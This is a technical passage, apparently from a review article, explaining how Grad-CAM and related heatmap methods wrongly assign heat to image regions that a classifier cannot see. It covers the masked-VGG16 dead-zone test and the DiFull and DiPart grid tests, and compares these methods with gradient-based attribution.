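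STACK-MIX pictures look odd, with a hard line between the two animals. For STACK-GEN, Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw whole scenes. They asked for a photo of an animal "stacked on top of" another of the same kind, and ChatGPT expanded each request before passing it to DALL·E 3. They then cropped the results to a square, with one animal mostly inside the dead zone and the other above it.

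Both animals belong to the same class because an unrelated animal in the dead zone, such as a goldfish below a dog, might activate few of the feature maps that raised the score. Even a faulty method might then highlight little of the dead zone.

The same choice makes the test harder than everyday use. Most photographs do not have a second animal of the predicted class in a part of the image that the network does not use, so the results should be closer to a bad case than to a typical one.

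Testing a network trained on ordinary photographs with composites cannot affect the answer for STACK-MIX, because the connected cells depend only on pixel rows 1 to 170, which come unaltered from a single photograph. The masked network therefore gives the composite exactly the same 1,000 scores as the original photograph. Grad-CAM's global weights are also the same for both pictures, because the gradients depend only on what reaches the head. Replacing the bottom of the photograph changes the Grad-CAM heatmap but not the network's decision.

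The network should therefore be wrong about STACK-MIX pictures roughly as often as about other ImageNet photographs, perhaps a third of the time. Taimeskhanov and colleagues always explain the predicted class and do not report how often it was correct. A wrong prediction does not invalidate the test, because the dead zone has no influence on any class. It does make the lower animal a weaker match for the class the heatmap explains, although a network that mistakes a breed of dog usually picks another breed.

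### How to read the measure

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the error as the size of the heatmap inside the dead zone relative to its size overall. Write $\Lambda$ for the heatmap after enlargement to 224 by 224 pixels. The norm $\lVert \Lambda \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and the measure is

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{171:224} \rVert}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert},$$

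where the numerator uses only pixel rows 171 to 224. They report it multiplied by 100. A map with no heat in the dead zone scores 0, which is the only correct result, and a map with all its heat there scores 100. Multiplying the whole map by a constant makes no difference.

Because $\mu$ is calculated with squares and a square root, it is usually larger than the percentage of the heat that falls in the dead zone. A completely uniform map has 24.1% of its heat in the dead zone but scores $100\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49.1. The same calculation for the other 170 rows gives 87.1, so the two scores do not add up to 100.

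Real heatmaps have hot spots. Suppose a map has two equally sized spots, one over each animal, and is cold elsewhere. If the two spots are equally hot, $\mu$ is 70.7. If the lower spot is half as hot as the upper one, $\mu$ is 44.7, and if it is a quarter as hot, $\mu$ is 24.3. A map with a score in the twenties can therefore have a clearly visible second spot.

### The results

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the 100 pictures in each set, with a uniform map added for comparison. The last column converts the STACK-MIX mean into the root-mean-square heat of pixels in the dead zone as a percentage of the root-mean-square heat of pixels elsewhere.

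| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN | Heat per pixel in the dead zone, relative to elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 | 36% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 | 38% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 | 41% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 | 43% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 | 53% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 | 61% |
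| *Uniform map* | *49.1* | *49.1* | *100%* |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 | 107% |

Grad-CAM scores well below a uniform map, so its heatmaps favour the part of the picture that the network can see. But a pixel in the dead zone still has about two fifths of the heat of a pixel elsewhere, when it should have none. Someone looking at such a map would reasonably conclude that the lower animal had influenced the answer.

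Grad-CAM's score below 49.1 does not by itself show that it detects the mask. The visible part of a STACK-MIX picture contains most of one photograph, usually with the animal in the middle, while the dead zone contains only the bottom strip of another. Some strips may contain little more than paws and grass. A method that highlighted animals regardless of what the network used could also score below a uniform map on such pictures.

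The two sets of pictures give nearly the same results, which helps to rule out an artefact. The hard line across each STACK-MIX picture might activate the filters and produce heat near the edge of the dead zone. STACK-GEN pictures have no such line, yet the methods with global weights score almost the same on them, apart from a moderate rise for Eigen-CAM.

With 100 pictures in each set, the standard error of a mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, or about 1.3 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX. There is no doubt that the fault exists, but the order of the methods is less certain. If the samples are treated as independent, Grad-CAM's mean is within two standard errors of the difference from those of Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and XGrad-CAM on both sets. Comparing the methods picture by picture might separate them, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues do not report this. Grad-CAM++, Opti-CAM and Eigen-CAM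 are clearly worse than Grad-CAM on this measure.

Grad-CAM's scores also have a larger spread than those of any other method except Eigen-CAM. Their standard deviation on STACK-MIX is more than half their mean, so the amount of heat in the dead zone varies widely between pictures. Negative weights probably explain part of this. Grad-CAM can give a feature map a negative weight, and a few such maps may cancel the heat of the others over the lower animal. Grad-CAM++, whose scores are higher and vary less, uses only positive gradients, so its weights are never negative and cannot cause this cancellation.

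Score-CAM and Opti-CAM cannot cancel heat either. Both get their weights from a softmax, so every weight is positive, and the feature maps have no negative values after ReLU. Any response in the dead zone therefore produces heat. Score-CAM still has the lowest mean of the seven faulty methods, possibly because of how it chooses weights. When it masks the image with a feature map that is active only in the dead zone, the mask hides everything the network can see, so the class score is low and the map gets little weight. Feature maps that are active over both animals do not lose weight in this way.

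HiResCAM's zeros were predictable, because the gradients it uses as weights are exactly zero in the nine disconnected rows. This is true for every picture, so the standard deviation is also zero.

Eigen-CAM had little chance of passing, because it uses neither the class score nor the head, and the mask is in the head. Reconnecting the lower rows without changing the convolutional layers would leave its map the same. On STACK-MIX, a uniform map would always score exactly 49.1. Eigen-CAM's mean score is statistically indistinguishable from that, but its individual scores vary by about 20 points, so its maps are not uniform. On STACK-GEN, it puts more heat per pixel in the dead zone than elsewhere.

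### Why optimising the weights does not help

Opti-CAM's result is more surprising because the method uses the network's output directly. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) chooses new weights for every image. It combines the feature maps using trial weights, enlarges the combined map, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that hot areas stay visible and cold areas go dark. It then runs the masked image through the network, adjusts the weights to raise the class score, and repeats.

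In this procedure, hot pixels stay visible and cold pixels go dark. Within the dead zone, neither outcome changes the class score, because the network cannot see those pixels. The optimisation therefore finds the weights that best reveal the upper animal, and those weights then apply to the whole of each feature map, including the part over the lower animal.

Scaling the map to a maximum of 1 indirectly penalises a very hot spot in the dead zone, because such a spot would make the rest of the map relatively dim, which would darken the upper animal and lower the score. This works against making the dead zone much hotter than the visible area, but it does not push the optimisation to make the dead zone cold.

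Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to adjust Opti-CAM's optimisation for their network. They tuned the learning rate and the number of steps to get a low "average drop", which measures how much the network's confidence falls when only the highlighted parts of an image remain visible. Heat in the dead zone has no effect on this number, so the tuning could not have revealed the problem. A user could reach an excellent average drop and still get maps that highlight an animal in the dead zone.

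The first version of the paper, from April 2024, had the same results for the other seven methods but did not include Opti-CAM. The authors added it in a revision that July. Ronan Sicre, one of the three authors, had helped develop Opti-CAM, so the table includes a poor result for an author's own method.

### Could the heat have come from the connected rows?

Software enlarges the 14 by 14 heatmap by blending the values of neighbouring cells, which spreads some heat beyond the cell where it arose. If enough heat spread down from the five connected rows, the methods could score above zero on $\mu$ without highlighting any disconnected cell.

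The connected cells are too far from the dead zone for blending to spread their heat into it. Blending mixes each pixel's value from the nearest rows of cells. The fifth row of cells, the lowest one connected to the head, is centred between pixel rows 72 and 73, and the sixth is centred between rows 88 and 89, so the fifth row has no influence from pixel row 89 down. HiResCAM's maps confirm this, because their heat comes only from the connected cells. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the enlarged maps are exactly zero from row 89 onwards, which is 82 rows above the dead zone, so they are also blank over pixels the network uses. All the heat in the dead zone comes from the bottom four rows of cells, none of which is connected to the head.

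Part of the heat over the lower animal may be a response to the upper one, because the bottom cells have receptive fields as tall as those of the other cells. A cell in the 11th row draws on pixels from row 71 down, and a cell in the last row draws on pixels from row 119 down. The heat is an error either way, because the head never uses these cells and the map places their heat on pixels that cannot affect the output. But the experiment does not separate heat caused by the lower animal from heat caused by the upper one. Running the same pictures with the dead zone painted black would have done so, at least for Grad-CAM, whose weights would stay the same.

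### What is missing from the experiment

The most useful missing number is $\mu$ for the unmasked network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had already trained that network, so they could have run the eight methods on it with the same 200 pictures. Without that number, we can't tell from the table how much the mask changed the heatmaps. If Grad-CAM also scored about 23 on the unmasked network, its maps hardly responded to the loss of nine rows of connections, but if it scored 45, they responded strongly, though not enough.

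The comparison would be imperfect because the two networks were trained separately and have different filters. Cutting the connections in the unmasked network after training could make the comparison closer, but that network's accuracy would probably drop more because it was trained with them.

The table also rests on a single trained network. Another training run would produce different filters and weights, and the standard deviations do not cover this variation because they describe only the differences between pictures. The dead zone is always at the bottom of the image, and the subjects are always animals. One clear case is still enough to show that the methods can highlight an unseen region, but these limits mean that 22.7 should not be quoted as Grad-CAM's error rate.

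All eight methods start from feature maps. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test methods that carry the gradient back to the pixels, which should give exactly zero in the dead zone, and they left LayerCAM for future work. In slides for a talk on the paper, they also list next steps: larger image sets, other networks such as ResNet, and other kinds of heatmap.

### Is the masked network too artificial?

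No one would deploy a classifier with most of the weights in its first fully connected layer fixed at zero, so a defender of Grad-CAM could argue that the experiment shows the method failing in a situation its users will never face.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a different use in mind. Their slides describe the masked network and the two sets of pictures as a "possible sanity check for saliency maps" (heatmaps), and in the paper they hope the framework will become a standard check. Such a check needs a case where the right answer is known in advance, which ordinary networks don't provide. People test a kitchen scale by seeing whether it reads zero when empty, although they never need to weigh nothing. If it reads 200 grams, they stop trusting it for flour too, even if they can't say how wrong it will be.

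The comparison with a scale would be unfair if someone had tampered with the network to make Grad-CAM fail. Heo, Joo and Moon did something like that in 2019, when they fine-tuned a network to make its Grad-CAM maps unreliable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the mask in their own network does not target any explanation method. The network learned to classify photographs through ordinary training that did not involve heatmaps.

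I think this answers the objection as far as the soundness of the test is concerned, but

 it leaves the size of the error in ordinary networks open. In the masked VGG16, the head treats the top and bottom of a feature map as differently as possible. An ordinary VGG16 learns weights for all 14 rows, and a pattern that counts in favour of "dog" near the top will often count in favour of "dog" near the bottom as well. A single weight for the whole map is then a better approximation, and the resulting heatmap should be less wrong.

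### Later work

No other group appears to have published a replication. In 2025, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau presented a short version, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in a track for the best papers of related conferences. It has the same table and no new experiments.

Grad-CAM and related methods are still widely used. Eshghi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that gradient-based methods are the reference point for most CAM research. They also wrote that gradients can vanish, saturate or become noisy in shallow layers, and can pick out features that change the score quickly but mean little. These are problems with the gradients themselves, whereas Grad-CAM's fault on the masked VGG16 comes from averaging the gradients.

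Two of the three authors have since questioned the kind of principle their test relies on. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) discuss an axiom called sensitivity. Like the dummy-player axiom, it requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes a model's output, which includes every pixel in the dead zone. They call sensitivity "overly restrictive" when combined with completeness, which requires all the features' scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline input.

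They consider what follows from combining both axioms with linearity, which requires the explanation of a sum of models to be the sum of their explanations. For a smooth model, any method that satisfies all three axioms gives scores close to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline. The gap depends on how curved the model is, and they prove a limit on the size of the gap under a further continuity assumption. Such methods may therefore share the known faults of multiplying gradients by inputs, such as a tendency to trace edges. Taimeskhanov and Garreau instead keep only linearity and build up explanations from very simple models.

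Their introductory example violates the sensitivity axiom. For a model with two inputs between 0 and 1, it scores each input by holding it fixed and averaging the output over all values of the other. If the model is $f(x, y) = y$, which ignores $x$, the score for $y$ is $y$ itself, but the score for $x$ is the average of $y$, or 1/2, which is an error by the standard of the dead-zone test.

Grad-CAM's heat in the dead zone is still more misleading than the score of 1/2. That score is the same for every value of $x$, so it gives no false information about any particular input, and a user who knew about it could subtract it. Grad-CAM's heat, however, changes with the picture. It is high where the filters find parts of an animal and low where they find nothing, so it looks like evidence that the network used the animal.

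## What do image grids with separate classifiers show?

The masked VGG16 is a single network with one dead zone, so the result may not hold for other classifiers. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics had already run a related test on several networks, using images made of four photographs in a grid. Each photograph has its own classifier, and the other three photographs cannot affect that classifier's output. The test was adapted from a simpler one, the Grid Pointing Game, in which the network can use the whole grid.

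### The Grid Pointing Game

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, designed a kind of network that produces its own heatmaps and needed a way to compare these with the output of Grad-CAM and other methods. An older test, the pointing game, checks whether the hottest point of a heatmap lies on the object. Böhle and colleagues instead joined $n \times n$ photographs of different classes into one image, produced a heatmap for each class in turn, and measured how much of the heat fell on the photograph of that class.

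Write $h(p)$ for the heat at pixel $p$, counting negative values as zero, $C$ for the cell that holds the photograph, and $G$ for the whole grid. The photograph's score is

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{\sum_{p \in C} h(p)}{\sum_{p \in G} h(p)}.$$

A map with all its heat in the right cell scores 1, and a uniform map scores $1/n^2$.

If a network recognises trains by the tracks, scoring its map against an outline of the train would penalise it for highlighting the tracks. Counting the whole cell avoids this problem, because the tracks are in the same photograph as the train. The game also needs only class labels, which every classification dataset has.

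The test needs photographs that the network classifies well. If the network cannot recognise a photograph shown alone, there is no reason to expect a heatmap to pick it out of a grid. Böhle and colleagues therefore chose the images with the highest scores for the correct class, 500 from CIFAR-10 and 250 from TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and arranged them in 3 by 3 grids.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, played the game with full-size ImageNet photographs in 2 by 2 grids, where a uniform map scores 0.25. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Each grid measures 448 by 448 pixels, twice the usual width and height, so its feature maps are larger too. VGG11 applies its head to every window of these maps that is the size of one photograph, then averages the results. Only four of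 the 64 window positions fit exactly over a single photograph, and the other 60 mix two or more.

### Mosaics

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar game in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, published the same year as Böhle and colleagues' work. Their mosaics contain two photographs of the class to explain and two of other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive heat that falls on the two photographs of the class to explain, so a uniform map scores 0.5. They wanted a test that did not depend on covering or distorting parts of an image. Each quarter of a mosaic is an unaltered photograph, and only the joins are unusual.

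Arias-Duart and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on a VGG16 trained to tell dogs from cats, using 2,812 mosaics for each of seven arrangements of the images. Scores tended to be higher when the two cats were next to each other.

In the mosaic test, Grad-CAM was consistently reliable across three networks and four datasets. This doesn't contradict the result on the masked VGG16, because the mosaic test could not have exposed the fault found there. Both photographs of the class in a mosaic are connected to the score, so a method that highlights the class wherever it appears gets full marks.

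Later versions score the grids differently. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also counts negative heat, which should fall on the photographs of other classes. Grad-CAM has no negative heat after ReLU, so only the original Focus score applies to it. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) returned to the 2 by 2 game but counted a map as a success if most of its 15,000 highest values fell in the correct quarter. Scores from different versions therefore cannot be compared.

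### The two dogs

A map that highlights the wrong cell of a grid may still accurately reflect what the network used. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog, one at the top left and the other at the bottom right. The network classifies each photograph correctly by itself. But when they covered small patches of the grid and recorded the change in the score for the first breed, covering patches of the second dog also changed the score. The two dogs share simple visual features, and the network used parts of the second dog as evidence for the first breed.

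Suppose the top-left dog contributes 8 points to the class score and the bottom-right dog contributes 2. A heatmap that divides its heat in the same proportion gets 0.8 in the Grid Pointing Game, while one that leaves out the second dog's contribution gets 1. The less faithful map gets the higher result because the game measures localisation.

Choosing only confident classifications does not prevent this, because confidence depends on the gap between class scores. Suppose a photograph of a malamute scores 15 for "malamute", 10 for "husky", and far lower for every other class. The network is then 99.3% confident in "malamute", but the photograph also contains a lot of evidence for "husky". In a grid with a husky in another cell, that evidence can raise the "husky" score.

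Arias-Duart and colleagues knew that evidence for a class can appear in photographs of other classes, so when a trustworthy method highlights the wrong photograph, they treat this as a clue to a bias in the network. This is reasonable if other evidence has already shown that the method is trustworthy. The Focus score alone cannot show this, because the same highlighting would count as a fault of the method in a ranking of methods and as a fault of the network in a search for biases.

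### Separate classifiers for each cell

To remove the doubt, Rao and colleagues cut the connections between the photographs. (Two of the three, Böhle and Schiele, had helped invent the Grid Pointing Game.) Their main test is DiFull, short for "fully disconnect":

1. Pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately, and place the resulting feature maps side by side in a grid.
2. Give each cell its own head, a copy of the network's original head with the same weights, connected only to that cell.
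3. Take the class score from the head of one cell, and compute a heatmap of the whole grid for that score.

The score for the top-left photograph is then exactly the score the network would give that photograph on its own. The other three photographs form an unseen region that covers three quarters of the image.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) explain in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, an extended version of the paper, why they did not blank out the other photographs. A blank patch can still affect the network's output through its shape or position, while a connection with a weight of zero carries no signal.

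DiFull also changes the photographs in the grid. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, and the other two belong to other classes. A method that highlights the class wherever it appears will therefore highlight a photograph that had no influence on the classifier's output.

Rao and colleagues concede that DiFull may seem artificial, so they added a milder version called DiPart. In DiPart, the whole grid passes through the convolutional layers together, as in the Grid Pointing Game, but each head still receives only the feature-map cells over its own photograph.

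| | Grid Pointing Game | DiPart | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the convolutional layers | Whole grid | Whole grid | One photograph at a time |
| Input to the head for the top-left photograph | Feature maps of all four cells | Feature maps of the top-left cell | Feature maps of the top-left cell |
| Pixels that can affect its score | All | Top-left photograph and nearby parts of the others | Top-left photograph only |
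| Class at the bottom right | Different from the other three | Same as top left | Same as top left |

In DiPart, the receptive field determines how much of the neighbouring photographs each head can draw on. The calculation used for the masked VGG16 gives VGG11's last feature maps a receptive field of 134 pixels, so the top-left head can draw on a strip 59 pixels wide beyond its own photograph. It can reach only a corner of the bottom-right photograph, about 7% of the area. ResNet18's receptive field is 435 pixels wide, so its top-left head can in principle reach more than 180 of the 224 pixel columns in the adjacent photograph. Heat on the bottom-right photograph may therefore reflect pixels that ResNet18's top-left head can use, which makes DiFull the safer test.

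### How the CAM family did

Rao and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM and LayerCAM, along with methods from outside the CAM family. Each method produced 2,000 heatmaps per network in each setting. The Grid Pointing Game used 500 grids with four heatmaps each. DiFull and DiPart each used 1,000 grids, with one heatmap for each of the two corners that share a class.

The 2022 paper covers VGG11 and ResNet18. The extended version adds VGG19, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet, for seven networks in all.

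In DiFull, a uniform map scores 0.25. A map that divides its heat equally between the two photographs of the class scores 0.5, and a map with no error scores 1. If the second photograph has half as much heat as the first and the rest of the grid has none, the score is 0.67. When a map has no positive heat at all, the formula divides by zero, so Rao and colleagues set the score to 0, the same score as a map with all its heat in the wrong place.

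With heatmaps from the last convolutional layer, where people normally use these methods, every class activation method except LayerCAM scored lower on DiFull than in the Grid Pointing Game because it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. LayerCAM localised perfectly because it multiplies each location by its own gradient, and the gradients in the disconnected cells are zero. Methods that carry gradients back to the pixels also localised almost perfectly. DiPart gave very similar results for the global-weight methods.

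The pattern was the same on all seven networks. It also held on CIFAR-10, where Rao and colleagues used a shortened VGG11 with 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 grids. They report the scores only in plots, so the direction of the drop is clearer than its exact size.

Grad-CAM did well in the Grid Pointing Game itself. The other methods in the family localised poorly on about half of the grids, even though no cell is disconnected there. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM have no negative weights, so they cannot cancel heat over a photograph of another class that shares features with the correct class.

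On earlier layers, all of the global-weight methods did much worse. When Rao and colleagues applied them at the input end of VGG11, the median score in the Grid Pointing Game was lower than a uniform map's. The heatmaps traced edges in all four photographs, regardless of class.

### Why Grad-CAM cannot average more than one half

For ResNet18, one can work out what Grad-CAM does in DiFull without running it. ResNet18 has the short head, with global average pooling and one linear layer. Each photograph has 7 × 7 = 49 cells per feature map, and the grid has 196. In DiFull, the score for the top-left photograph is

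$$S = b + \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{49} \sum_{(i,j) \in \text{top left}} A_k(i,j) \right).$$

The gradient is $w_k/49$ in the 49 top-left cells and zero in the other 147. Averaged over the whole grid, it is $w_k/196$, and the Grad-CAM map is

$$L(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{1}{196} \sum_k w_k A_k(i,j) \right)$$

at every location, connected or not. Apart from the constant and the ReLU, this is the original class activation map. The bottom-right photograph therefore gets the heat that CAM would give it if someone ran the network on that photograph alone and asked about the same class. The network is at least 99% confident in that class for both photographs, so both should be hot.

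If the score comes from the bottom-right head instead, Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap, because the class, the weights $w_k$ and the feature maps are unchanged. The correct cell, however, is now in the opposite corner. The two scores for this grid are the shares of one heatmap that fall in two different cells, so they add up to at most 1. Since Rao and colleagues scored both corners of every grid, Grad-CAM's mean score on ResNet18 in DiFull cannot exceed 0.5. The same limit applies to every network that ends in global average pooling, which is five of the seven, all but VGG11 and VGG19.

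If all four cells are connected, as in the Grid Pointing Game, the gradient is $w_k/196$ everywhere, so its average is again $w_k/196$. For a given grid of photographs, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 therefore gives the same map in DiPart as on the fully connected network. In DiFull, the map differs only because the convolutional layers no longer mix pixels from different cells. On the connected network, the map correctly shows how much each location in the head's input contributes to the score. In DiPart, three of the four cells are disconnected from the head, so most of the same map is wrong.

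The Grid Pointing Game uses four different classes, while DiFull repeats one, so the comparison changes the photographs as well as the connections. On networks with global average pooling, Grad-CAM hardly responds to the cut connections, so almost all of its drop in score between the two tests must come from the repeated class. The drop therefore measures how much heat a second photograph of that class attracts. A DiFull grid with four different classes would probably have given Grad-CAM a good score, even though its heatmaps would have reflected the missing connections no better.

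The argument is less strict for VGG11 and VGG19 because their heads have fully connected layers with ReLU. The gradients therefore depend on which photograph is connected, and the two corners can produce different global weights. The mean score could then rise above 0.5, but the second photograph still gets heat because each weight applies to the whole grid.

### Averaging the maps from best to worst

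A few striking examples could mislead readers about how often a method fails, so Rao and colleagues averaged heatmaps over many grids. They could do this because the right and wrong cells are always in the same places; averaging would make no sense for ordinary photographs. They call the procedure AggAtt, for aggregate attributions, where "attribution" means the heat a method assigns.

Rao and colleagues sorted all the maps for the top-left cell by score from best to worst, divided them into six groups and averaged each group. The groups cover the best 2%, the next 3%, two groups of 45% each, then 3% and the worst 2%. With 1,000 top-left maps in DiFull, the best and worst groups contain 20 maps each. The researchers made the end groups small because most methods behaved consistently over a wide range of grids and differed mainly at the extremes.

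For Grad-CAM on DiFull, the averages show heat at the top left and the bottom right, most clearly in the groups with the best scores. A few unusual photographs cannot explain this pattern. Even where Grad-CAM localised best, it tended to highlight the disconnected photograph.

The two photographs of other classes serve as a control. They also contain objects and are just as disconnected as the bottom-right photograph, but Grad-CAM gives them less heat. Grad-CAM is therefore responding to the class, but it cannot distinguish an instance of that class that the network used from one that it did not.

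Rao and colleagues also applied AggAtt to the Grid Pointing Game. In the worst groups, Grad-CAM highlighted other photographs that had features consistent with the top-left class. They do not call these maps wrong, since the network may well have used those features. The formula above supports their caution for ResNet18, because heat anywhere in the connected grid reflects a positive contribution to the head's score.

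### Comparison with the masked network

In the masked VGG16, some of the heat in the dead zone could have been a response to the visible animal. DiFull rules this out because its convolutional layers process each photograph separately, so heat on the bottom-right photograph can only be a response to that photograph's contents.

DiFull also needs no training, so repeating it on new networks takes little compute. It uses published networks with their original weights, and each head classifies its photograph as accurately as before, whereas masking lowered VGG16's accuracy by five percentage points. The convolutional layers do the same amount of computation as in the Grid Pointing Game, and VGG11's head runs four times per grid instead of 64.

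In DiFull, connected and disconnected cells are next to each other, so enlarging the heatmap spreads a little heat across the border between them. Enlargement cannot spread heat into the masked network's dead zone. Even a method with no error on the feature maps can therefore score slightly below 1 on DiFull.

The masked network is also more natural than DiFull, which is four classifiers side by side. It is a single classifier that takes one picture and gives one answer, and it learned to work without the lower rows. Someone who wanted to explain DiFull's top-left photograph would have no reason to include the other three in the heatmap, and on that photograph alone, Grad-CAM would be exact for ResNet18's head. The errors on the five networks with global average pooling arise only because DiFull replaced global pooling with local pooling. They confirm the mechanism, but they are not evidence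 that Grad-CAM misleads people who use those networks normally.

Rao and colleagues do see a practical case in networks that learn to rely on a fixed part of the image. For example, a classifier for pictures from a fixed camera might learn to ignore everything outside one area. The masked VGG16 is closer to that situation than a grid of separate classifiers.

DiFull can detect heat in cells that are not connected to the classifier, but it cannot tell whether heat within the connected cell is in the right place, because it has no correct map to compare with. Rao and colleagues state this limitation. If the top-left photograph shows a dog on a lawn, a map that highlights only a patch of grass in that photograph scores a perfect 1, even if the network relied only on the dog.

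## Why do gradient-based methods pass the test, and what does passing prove?

Rao and colleagues also ran DiFull on gradient-based and perturbation-based methods, which normally assign heat to pixels rather than to cells of the last feature maps. Nearly all of them assigned no heat to the disconnected photographs. The reason they passed also limits what we can learn about a method from a good DiFull score.

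### Heatmaps made from pixels

Three of the methods use ordinary derivatives of the class score. The formulas follow *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). In them, $x_p$ is the value of pixel $p$, and $\bar{x}$ is a baseline image, often a black one, that represents the absence of content.

| Method | Heat at pixel $p$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $\partial S/\partial x_p$ |
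| Input×Gradient | $x_p \cdot \partial S/\partial x_p$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $(x_p-\bar{x}_p)\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x}+t(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_p}\,dt$ |

Integrated Gradients averages the derivative over a series of images that fade in from the baseline to the full picture. This helps when a score levels off. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with a pixel's value until the value reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the pixel's value is 3, the gradient is zero, although the pixel matters. Along the path from 0 to 3, the derivative is 1 for the first third and 0 afterwards, so it averages 1/3. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the pixel's change of 3, which gives 1.

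Ordinary backpropagation stops the gradient at any ReLU whose input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also stops it wherever the gradient itself is negative, which makes the maps look cleaner.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, in the same way until it reaches the pixels. Under the $z^+$ rule, one of several for dividing relevance, units that raise a value in the next layer split that value's relevance in proportion to how much each raises it, and units that lower it get nothing.

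Perturbation-based methods need only the network's output. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image and records how far the score falls at each position. RISE scores many copies of the image, each with random parts covered, and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which it stayed visible.

### Why an unseen pixel gets zero

Changing an unseen pixel never changes the class score, so the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel is zero. Input×Gradient multiplies the pixel's value by this derivative, so it gives zero too. Integrated Gradients also gives zero, because the pixel has no effect in any image and the derivative is therefore zero all along the path from the baseline. Occlusion gives zero because covering the pixel leaves the score unchanged.

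This argument does not cover Guided Backpropagation or LRP, which do not compute derivatives of the score. They also give zero in DiFull, because both send a signal backwards through the network's connections and a connection with a weight of zero passes nothing on.

Occlusion can produce a small error at the edge of the unseen region, because a patch that straddles the border covers some pixels that matter, and the resulting drop in the score counts towards every pixel under the patch. Rao and colleagues used patches 16 pixels wide on the image, so the error reaches at most 15 pixels into a neighbouring photograph that is 224 pixels wide. On the last feature maps they used patches five cells wide, so in ResNet18 the error can cover up to four of the seven cells across a photograph.

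RISE gives unseen pixels nonzero values because it averages scores rather than differences between scores. Suppose an image has one part the network can see and one it cannot, and each is uncovered in half of the masked copies. The score is 10 when the seen part is uncovered and 0 when it is covered. The seen part gets an average of 10, and the unseen part gets 5 because the seen part is also uncovered in half of the copies that show the unseen part. More masks make the 5 more precise but do not bring it closer to zero. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks and got similar results when they tried 6,000 in some of the experiments. Subtracting the average score over all the masks would remove the error, apart from random noise.

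### Good on DiFull, poor on the connected grid

The DiFull results match these arguments. The gradient-based methods localised almost perfectly at every layer, with small losses from enlarging coarse maps. Occlusion also did well, though slightly worse on later layers. RISE did poorly at all layers. Its maps were well localised for about half of the images and noisy for the rest, perhaps because the average score under random masks varies from image to image.

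Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients did badly at the input layer in the Grid Pointing Game, where every photograph can affect the score. Their maps were noisy, and positive heat was nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it.

Such a map may still accurately describe the calculation. In a network built from ReLU and linear layers, the Input×Gradient values add up to the class score, apart from the effect of the constants that layers add. But large positive and negative values often lie side by side and mostly cancel, and only the positive ones count in the game. Suppose the right cell contains +60 and −40, and each of the other three contains +50 and −55. Only the right cell raises the score on balance, by 20, but its share of the positive heat is 60/210, or 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a uniform map.

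### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM did much better than these methods in the Grid Pointing Game, but it had an easier task. It normally starts from the last feature maps and explains only the head, while Integrated Gradients normally explains the whole network. Rao and colleagues therefore ran every method on the image, on a middle layer and on the last convolutional layer. For the two later layers, they treated the earlier part of the network as fixed preprocessing and used that layer's feature maps as the input.

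At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Since Grad-CAM does badly on earlier layers, most of its apparent advantage came from being used at the last one. Rao and colleagues later found the same trend at every depth of seven networks. Grad-CAM localised poorly except near the last layer, while the other two methods improved steadily towards it.

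For the five networks with global average pooling, the agreement at the last layer follows from the formulas. When all cells are connected, averaging the gradients changes nothing, so Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give the same map as Grad-CAM before ReLU. The result is more informative for VGG11 and VGG19, whose heads have several layers.

On DiFull the methods differ even at the last layer, because Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients keep the zeros that Grad-CAM loses when it averages the gradients. Rao and colleagues suggest using either method at the last layer instead of Grad-CAM when a coarse map is enough. At that layer, Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature map, as HiResCAM does.

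### Smoothing the maps

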